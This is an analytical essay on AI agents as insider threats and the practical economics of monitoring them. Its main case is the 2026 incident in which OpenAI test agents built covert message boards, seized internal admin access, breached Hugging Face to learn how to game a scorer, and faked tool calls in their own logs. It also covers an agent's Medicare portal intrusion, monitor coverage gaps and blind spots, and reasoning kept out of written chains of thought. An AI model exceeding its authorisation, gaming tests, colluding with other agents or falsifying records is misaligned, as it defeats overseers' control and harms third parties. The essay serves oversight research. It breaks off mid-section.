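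Shlegeris worries about how many AI agents there would be. A company protects itself from its users with fixed, automatic rules. For example, its website won't show a customer another customer's messages, whatever she types. Such rules work because users need little access, and they have to be automatic because there are so many users. Engineers need much more access, so companies have colleagues review their work, which is practical because there are few engineers. Shlegeris argues that AI agents doing engineers' jobs would combine the hard parts of both problems, because they would have as much access as insiders and be as numerous as outsiders.

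He isn't certain that AI agents will need such broad access, and they may not. An AI agent can request permission for one file at a time, a thousand times a day, and won't quit over it as a person might. But a person or another system has to grant those requests, and Kelly's account of government security suggests how inconvenient strict limits can become. He worked in the office every day of the COVID pandemic and couldn't take his phone inside.

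Having a large number of AI agents makes it less likely that anyone reads a given agent's record, though the record is no less complete. Shlegeris's comparison with outsiders also leaves out a benefit. Misconduct by one copy of a model is evidence about the other copies, whereas the FBI learns little about a spy's colleagues when it catches him.

It is harder to respond to suspicions about a model than about a person. Before arresting Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow, the FBI moved him to a job where he no longer saw sensitive information. Shlegeris told Kelly that when a company loses trust in a model, it is as if it had become suspicious of all its employees at once, and it can hardly fire everybody. Requiring a second approval is also less useful if it comes from another copy of the same model, because both copies may have the same fault.

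Apollo Research calls the risk from AI insiders "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. The comparison concerns what an insider can do with authorised access, so AI systems could be just as dangerous as people and still be easier to investigate. Apollo also points out that most US insider rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Programmes that continuously vet staff and monitor users of classified networks may therefore not cover AI models. An agency following those rules could watch its clerks more closely than its AI agents, even though the agents are easier to watch.

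### Privacy and the right not to be tested

An employer could test its staff by picking an employee at random and having an actor offer them money for secrets. Kelly said that this would be highly unusual in government and that investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion first. One worry is entrapment, which means inducing somebody to commit an offence they weren't otherwise inclined to commit. Stings are also slow and expensive, partly because insiders who sell secrets carefully hide their identities and seldom accept a stranger's offer.

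Milder tests are common. Airport security officials try to get weapons past their own screeners, and employers send staff fake phishing emails. Kelly once fell for one of these emails, but he had never heard of anybody losing their job for doing so.

Kelly observed that an AI model "doesn't have constitutional rights, the employee does". Shlegeris added that the effort of running stings also matters less with a model, which does so much work that it resembles an employee who lives for a million years. An employer could justify spending a thousand person-years on stings against such an employee. Entrapment may not be a legal problem with a model, but if testers need an elaborate temptation to make it misbehave, the result may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary work.

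People also have privacy in a more basic sense, because nobody can read their thoughts. The privacy rules that restrict access to AI transcripts mostly protect people, such as customers whose medical or legal secrets appear in them. Some philosophers have asked whether AI systems themselves might have a claim to privacy. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, summarises a 2025 paper by Long, Sebo and Sims on the tension between AI safety and AI welfare. They argue that if developers used standard safety methods on a being that mattered morally, confinement would resemble captivity, and inspecting its internals would be a form of surveillance that raises privacy concerns.

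The privacy objection depends on whether AI systems matter morally, which nobody has settled. If they did, the objection would be most serious for the methods that make AI systems easier to observe than people. A developer who reads a model's activations is looking at the computation itself, whereas an employer who searches an employee's desk doesn't see her thoughts. A right to privacy for AI systems would reduce the advantage developers now have in watching them.

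*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) discusses the same tension and notes that many safety tests deceive the model about its situation, as a sting deceives an employee. Its main argument is that if models have internal states that work like welfare, those states will affect their behaviour, so safety researchers have a reason to study them whether or not the models can suffer or have moral status.

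The idea that surveillance is harmful could also affect how AI systems treat one another. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent concerned for other agents' welfare would shield them from monitoring. That would be a particular problem where developers use one model to check another. Researchers haven't yet shown that such concern leads current models to collude, and the paper doesn't rule out that it could make agents safer.

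## AI incidents of 2026 that were recorded but not noticed in time

The reply to Karnofsky assumes that somebody reads the record in time to act on it. In the payment example, the log contained the wrong limit from 14:03, but that didn't help the company until someone looked. Before a record can prevent harm, someone has to notice that part of it is suspicious and understand what is happening, and someone with the authority to stop the activity has to do so. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had the recordings, but its staff took these steps too late.

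### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

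The trouble began well before July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal service that supplies software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became an unofficial message board. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw both an agent using the board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

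Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked out the service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Agents set up a new message board on 8 July.

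The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running their own code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but didn't know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its detailed logs. These events showed what the intruder did, but the transcripts that explained its actions were on OpenAI's computers.

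OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. It discovered its agents' part in the breach through a separate alert two days later, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and solved one of the test's tasks three minutes before the shutdown began.

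On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own breach. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and told the public the next day. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI, which had the transcripts, took another week to connect it to its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs. "Failed to act" fits the early signs better. In May and June, employees noticed the agents' behaviour and let it continue. In July, they repaired the damage to the service without understanding how the agents were using it.

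### What investigators learned from the transcripts

OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, all of which include the agents' written reasoning. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that posted it and read what that agent had written to itself beforehand, a kind of record that nobody investigating a human conspiracy has.

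The agents' reasoning changed the accepted account of their motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the codes that count as proof of success. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how each agent got its code. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, they attacked another company for clues about how to defeat the check they expected. This would have been very hard to work out from a log of their actions alone.

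The evidence on motive isn't conclusive. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 as mainly interested in task solutions or other agents' work. METR found the two motives hard to separate and didn't check the classification carefully. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. According to both accounts, impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

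The transcripts also show that the agents had enough information to recognise that they were exceeding their authorisation. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Karnofsky assumes that AI copies would coordinate, and these agents did so quickly. About 700 were taking part by the afternoon of the attack's first day. The agent that founded the board had been running a project to fool the scorer, and another agent took it over and sent out hundreds of assignments. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to that second agent. The agents developed rules for who could change shared files and who could veto a risky step. Some with little computing budget left ran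 experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One volunteer wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

The coordination often went wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, then took their silence as agreement. METR couldn't tell how much the cooperation helped overall, and by 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to cheat the scorer. Their shared goal, passing a test, was also much narrower than the one in Karnofsky's scenario. But they had found one another and divided up the work without being told to, while OpenAI believed they were isolated.

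Most of the agents' messages were in compressed English, written in capitals and joined by underscores. The first on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because its task seemed impossible. No other part of the target program used the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. Someone who saw that line in a server log could easily mistake it for a file name.

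METR's investigators struggled to interpret such shorthand messages without a lot of context. Other agents often seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Anyone who knew the tasks and abbreviations could have read these messages, unlike innocent-looking messages with a hidden meaning. The board also held files that agents had encoded and split into pieces. METR identified 5,855 of these and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer.

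### What the record could not settle

METR estimates that its records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, and some agents had exchanged files through outside services. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the runs ended them but doesn't know what, so nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

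Agents can now falsify parts of their own records, at least on a small scale. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain tool calls that an agent had faked, so the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The fakes METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out better ones. Agents that wrote about tampering always said they did it to fool the automatic scorer, never to fool people. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the two mean different logs or different runs.

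No person read the whole record. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The copies wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, containing errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. One agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the AI-written summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive.

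GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no case in which the model lied to protect the agents, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. Their remit didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Even with these gaps, the investigators established within weeks who organised the attack, how it spread and, with less certainty, why the agents joined. They didn't have to rely on what any suspect chose to tell them afterwards. But they already knew that there had been an attack, roughly when it happened and which transcripts to ask for. A monitor reading the same material in early July would have known none of this, and would have had far more ordinary activity to read through.

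### Whether earlier reading would have stopped the attack

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly on its employees' coding agents and much less on research runs. The transcripts recorded the agents' reasoning, but no monitor was checking them for this kind of behavior.

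The claim is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But it is a company's judgement of its own system, made after it knew what to look for, and METR didn't check it. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the run continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. These changes may help more than extra monitoring would, though they will interrupt a lot of harmless work if the monitor raises many false alarms.

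### An Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a health statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The site blocked access to some of the information, and the agent found a way around the block. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

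The harm appears to have been small. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the company found no evidence of access to patient records. The Australian government at first feared the agent had also got into three other public bodies' websites, but later described those visits as normal use of public information.

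OpenAI found the Medicare episode on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past agent activity it had begun partly because of Hugging Face. The agent's task had presumably ended long before, and there is no report of anyone stopping it. On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government, on 15 September. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* gives the same date. The public learned of the episode on 24 September.

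Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the 84 days between the breach and its email. A better monitor could have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach, but OpenAI then took another 30 days to send the email. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim the same day it made the connection. Until the email arrived, the Australian government had no access to the transcript and apparently did not suspect a breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the breach.

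### The delays compared with those of a human spy

Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, first sold secrets in 1979 and spied on and off until his arrest on 18 February 2001. In 1990, his brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, told a superior that Hanssen might be a spy, but nobody followed it up. Hanssen later searched the FBI's case database for his own name to see whether he was under investigation. The database logged those searches, but they didn't lead the FBI to him. The FBI identified him in late 2000 from a file it had bought from a former Russian intelligence officer.

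| Case | Recorded | Noticed | Understood | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 July (warning signs around 26 May, on 27 June and on 5 July) | 20 July | 19–25 July |
| Hugging Face, by the victim | 11–13 July 2026 | By 13 July | 20 July, when OpenAI explained | 13 July |
| Medicare, by OpenAI | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | In part; the Australian investigation was still open in late September | No reported stop |
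| Hanssen, by the FBI | 1979–2001, in part | 1990, but not followed up | Late 2000 | 18 February 2001 |

OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents and 54 days to find the Medicare breach, while the FBI took more than 20 years to identify Robert Hanssen as a spy. Hanssen is an extreme case, but any other spy one might plausibly choose for the comparison also took longer to identify.

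The comparison looks worse for OpenAI when it includes the speed of the harm. Hanssen was still spying when the FBI arrested him, so the arrest stopped him from selling more secrets. The agents had lost their access to Hugging Face a week before OpenAI knew they had been there. To prevent harm from agents that can spread through a company's servers in 13 hours, somebody has to notice, understand and stop them within that time.

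Hanssen also worked hard to avoid detection, and he never told his Russian handlers his name. The agents weren't trying to hide from OpenAI's staff, as far as METR could tell, and many wrote out their plans in transcripts that the company kept. Agents that did try to hide from people would probably take longer to find.

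## The cost of monitoring at deployment scale

OpenAI stored transcripts in which the Hugging Face attackers described what they were doing, but before the attack it ran its monitors mainly on other work. To extend monitoring to everything, a company has to store the transcripts, pay for a model to read them, and employ people to check whatever the model flags. If the company wants to stop a harmful action before it happens, the agent also has to wait while the check runs.

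### How much text agents produce

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering inside the company at any one time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's other figures how many transcripts those agents produce. Anthropic's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50–100 million a week, or about 7–14 million a day. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leaves out its customers' agents.

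A single AI project can produce an enormous amount of text. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the agents generated 130 billion tokens. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500–4,500 years to read that much.

Storing the text is easy. A token is about four characters of English, so 130 billion tokens take up about 520 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Ten million transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take up 4 terabytes. If a company produced that many every day and storage cost two cents per gigabyte per month, it could keep the last 30 days of transcripts for about $2,400 a month.

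### Paying a model to read

Providers charge several times more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. Suppose a strong model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and a cheap model costs $1 and $5. The ratio between these illustrative prices matters more than the amounts. The strong model completes a task, leaving a transcript of 100,000 tokens. It wrote 20,000 of them, and the rest are instructions, files and tool outputs.

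| Job | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model does the task | 80,000 | 20,000 | $0.90 |
| Cheap model checks the transcript | 100,000 | 200 | $0.10 |
| Strong model checks the transcript | 100,000 | 200 | $0.51 |

Monitoring with the cheap reader adds about 11% to the cost of the task, and monitoring with the strong reader adds about 56%. At ten million such transcripts a day, the work costs $9 million a day, and monitoring adds about $1 million with the cheap reader or about $5 million with the strong one.

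The $9 million estimate is probably too low. An agent's software resends the whole transcript so far to the model at every tool call, and providers usually charge for the repeated text, even if at a discount. A monitor that reads each transcript once, at the end, avoids that expense, but one that checks every action beforehand has to reread the text too.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek expects the extra 20% to reduce profit margins and make it harder for new companies to build leading models. That may overstate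 the effect, because the percentage applies only to the cost of running the monitored models, not to a developer's total spending.

A monitoring overhead of 20% is manageable even in Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million AI copies. A developer with a fixed amount of hardware would use one unit for monitoring for every five used for work, leaving enough to run 250 million working copies.

At these prices, though, a monitor can only skim each transcript. Nobody could afford to read ten million transcripts a day as closely as METR's investigators read those from the Hugging Face attack. They used about $400,000 of computing credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. Those transcripts were much longer than the one in the example, and the investigators wanted a detailed account of who did what.

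### When the reader is weaker than the writer

A cheap model is smaller and less able, so it will miss some misconduct. It would probably catch the extra zero in the payment script, because the correct limit and the wrong one both appear in the transcript and comparing them takes little skill. It could miss a flaw planted in an encryption program, because if it lacks the mathematical ability to detect why the program is unsafe, the transcript will look like ordinary competent work. It would also have to rely more on the agent's own description of what it did, which a dishonest agent would write carefully.

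A weak reader may raise more false alarms as well, since an unfamiliar technique can look suspicious to a model that doesn't understand it.

Having a stronger model review flagged transcripts removes many false alarms at little cost. If the cheap model flags one transcript in a thousand, the stronger model has 10,000 a day to review, for about $5,000. But it reviews only flagged transcripts, so if the cheap model misses half of the sabotage, the whole system can't catch more than half.

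A developer could use its strongest model to monitor copies of itself. The monitor would then be as capable as the agent, for about half the price of the original work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee or even collude with them. Using an older model from the same company is a compromise, and Anthropic appears to have chosen it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the company's report, lists Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 as the monitors. Anthropic's agents by then included Mythos 5, which the company considered a meaningful leap in offensive cyber ability.

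### Ten harmful transcripts in ten million

Suppose agents produce 10 million transcripts a day, about the volume implied by Anthropic's figures, and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

true alarms = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Only about one in 1,100 flagged transcripts is harmful. That is worse than the one in 200 from the polygraph example because harmful transcripts are much rarer than spies were in that example. This is true even though the monitor has a far lower false positive rate than the polygraph.

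At ten minutes per flag, human review of a day's flags would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 reviewers working eight hours each. Covering weekends would raise that to about 290 employees. At $150,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost about $44 million, compared with about $370 million for the cheap model's reading. The reviewers cost less, but a company can't hire 290 people who understand its research code as quickly as it can buy more machine reading.

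The work would also be dull. Each reviewer would read 48 transcripts a day and see a harmful one about once every 23 working days, so many reviewers would probably stop expecting to see any.

Better filtering changes the staffing dramatically:

| Monitoring | Harmful transcripts caught per day | False alarms per day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10,000 | 208 |
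| Monitor wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 21 |
| Monitor wrongly flags 0.001% | 9 | 100 | About 2 |
| 0.1% monitor, then a filter that keeps 90% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 8 | 100 | About 2 |
| 0.1% monitor, then a filter that keeps 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 8 | 1,000 | 21 |

The good filter reduces the number of reviewers needed by more than 200 but misses about one harmful transcript a day. It is uncertain whether a real filter would do so well, because one built on a model similar to the first monitor's may wrongly flag the same innocent transcripts.

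Ten minutes per flagged transcript is also optimistic. A transcript of 100,000 tokens holds about 75,000 words, which takes more than five hours to read at a normal speed. Reading every flagged transcript in full would take about 6,500 reviewers instead of 208. In ten minutes, a reviewer can read only an extract or a summary, which another model probably wrote.

Anthropic's filters leave far fewer transcripts for people to read than any row of the table. Its monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, AI models filter and summarise them, and people read about 50. At ten minutes each, reading them would take one person about one working day a week. People read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's published figures imply that its monitors escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' transcripts for review.

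So few human readers could be enough if the filters discarded only harmless transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Nobody outside the company can therefore say how many of the 99,950 transcripts that people don't read are harmful.

### Making the agent wait

A check can prevent an action only if it finishes before the action is taken. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls in an hour. An automatic check that takes two seconds per call would add nearly seven minutes, while a person who takes one minute to approve each call would add more than three hours.

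Companies already feel this pressure. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for the next instruction, which has little to do with safety, but removing all of it would let the same work finish in a fifth of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck. As agents get faster, each remaining human check holds up more work.

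Letting the agent act and reading the transcript afterwards is cheaper, but any delay then affects whoever has to repair the damage. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. Staff then have another 30 minutes, a limit introduced after the Hugging Face attack, to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if both targets were met. In one OpenAI incident that September, according to Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week.

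A large incident would make the delays longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week, a backlog that would take 100 weeks to clear. They accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, and people investigating one incident would surely group similar flags together. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only 13 hours, so even a much faster review could finish too late.

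Some monitors block actions before they happen. Pistillo and colleagues point out that these monitors generally stop a single action and leave the agent running, so it can look for another way to do the same thing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic cover

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026. Before then, it monitored coding agents and otherwise concentrated on its most advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, it also requires monitoring of any other use with tools.

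The rule is broad, but it doesn't cover every workload connected to tools. It excludes models weaker than Sol and ordinary use of Sol outside training and evaluations, though other monitoring may cover some of that use. The announcement describes what OpenAI requires but doesn't give the share of activity that its monitors read.

The more detailed figures below come from Anthropic's August report, as set out by ai.rud.is. They show how much of each type of internal traffic the company's monitors read. An output is what the model returns from one request.

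| Internal traffic | Share read | What the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | All | Output only |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Output only |
| Tool calls with important effects, from common coding agents | 25% | Input and output |
| Other requests with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Input and output |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Input and output |

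An agent's output may not show what the user asked for, so a monitor that is given only the output can't always detect whether the agent went beyond the request.

Low sampling rates are less hopeless than they look if many copies misbehave. If a monitor reads a random share c of transcripts and n of them are harmful, the chance that it reads at least one harmful transcript is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If a monitor reads a random 0.2% of transcripts, and 700 agents (as many as joined the attack on Hugging Face) each leave one harmful transcript, the monitor has about a 75% chance of reading at least one of them. At 0.02%, the chance is about 13%. The monitor still has to recognise the harm, but a conspiracy of many copies gives it many chances. Sampling works badly against one agent that does serious damage once, because even at the higher rate that agent's transcript has only a one in 500 chance of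 being read.

Monitoring can't help with activity that nobody logs. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers holding very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks, but monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

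Anthropic and OpenAI both report nearly complete coverage in some settings. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's claim applies to its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI says it monitors its leading models in "most" deployment settings. Agents have also sometimes run with monitoring switched off, which a coverage figure may not reflect.

### What outsiders can't judge

Coverage is a poor measure of how much harm a monitoring system catches. To test how much their systems catch, OpenAI and Anthropic use synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned AI might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that outsiders still can't assess the overall effectiveness of either company's monitoring.

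Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks then pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. In the worked example, this would mean publishing the monitor's 90% but not the figure for the second filter. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI replies that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. As far as GovAI knew, no other company had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

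It recommends that companies:

1. report the fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that their filters send to human review
3. report the fraction of those attacks that reviewers then escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks they are worried about, because the results of the tests are otherwise uninformative.

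The first three fractions multiply. If a company monitors 50% of its traffic and passes 80% of the attacks in that traffic to reviewers, who escalate 90% of those, it will catch 36% of all attacks, assuming attacks are no more common in the unmonitored half.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a direct test in which a company plants flaws, such as a malicious code change, throughout its agents' activity and counts how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. Flaws planted in unmonitored activity would count as misses, so the company couldn't improve its score by testing only the activity it monitors. The researchers know of no published test of the human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

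The last of GovAI's recommendations is the hardest to satisfy with published numbers, since outsiders would need to see the attacks to judge whether they were realistic. One answer is to give independent evaluators access like an employee's and have them publish detailed reports at least quarterly, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. In a pilot in early 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to giving independent evaluators that kind of access.

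### How customer privacy limits coverage

A developer can read its own agents' transcripts without asking anyone outside the company. Some customers' contracts, however, forbid the developer to keep their transcripts. A model could still check this text as it passes through without storing it, but a reviewer would then have no transcript to read if the model raised an alarm.

Anthropic intends to keep transcripts from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers whose transcripts it doesn't currently store. According to ai.rud.is, its reason is that a hacking campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. The company says it had to look across many requests to catch several attacks in which someone used a customer's stolen account against that customer. Customers in heavily regulated industries may leave as a result.

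Stored transcripts also let a company recover from its own mistakes. For almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations with Claude without the filters that block help with biological weapons, and the same setting stopped it recording what the filters would have flagged. This affected about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the flagged transcripts came from deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. If it had kept the conversations for only 30 days, it could have reviewed only about a month of them.

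Mistaken flags harm customers more than they harm a developer's own agents. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every ten appeals. The number of wrongful bans could be higher, because some people won't have appealed, though many of the accounts may have belonged to spammers with no reason to appeal. A customer flagged by mistake loses some privacy even if they keep their account. If the 10 million transcripts in the worked example came from customers, reviewers would look through about 10,000 innocent ones every day.

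## What written reasoning reveals

Monitoring every transcript is worthwhile only if the transcripts contain evidence of misconduct. In the payment example, the agent's actions looked the same whether it had miscounted the zeros or raised the limit on purpose. Its chain of thought could show which happened, but only if the model wrote down what led to the edit, and models don't always have to write down their reasoning.

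### Why long calculations have to pass through text

Because a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as written text, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps, each needing the result of the one before, fit into one run. Counting one step per layer, a model with L layers that writes t tokens before its answer can carry out a chain of at most

(t + 1) × L

steps.

A hypothetical toy model can do three arithmetic steps per run, each using the result of the one before. Someone asks it to start with 7, add 5, multiply by 3, subtract 4, halve the result, add 9, double it, subtract 8, divide by 6 and add 4.

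| Run | Starts from | Works out internally | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12, 36 | 32 |
| 2 | 32 | 16, 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 42, 7 | 11 |

The transcript reads "32, 50, 11". The model has to write 32 and 50 because it can't get to the answer without them, but it can leave out the other six intermediate results. In general, if a calculation has n dependent steps and the model can do d of them per run, it must write at least n/d − 1 intermediate results, rounded up.

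Whether the toy model needs to write out its working depends on how many steps must happen in sequence, not on the total number of operations. The sum 3×4 + 5×6 + 7×8 + 9×2 takes seven operations, but the model can do the four multiplications in parallel, add the products in two pairs, and then add the two totals. That is only three sequential steps, so it can write the answer, 116, without any working.

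Real models have dozens of layers, and one multiplication may take several of them, so nobody can look up how much a given model can do before it has to write. The amount is also growing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on British government tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

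### Needing to write and tending to write

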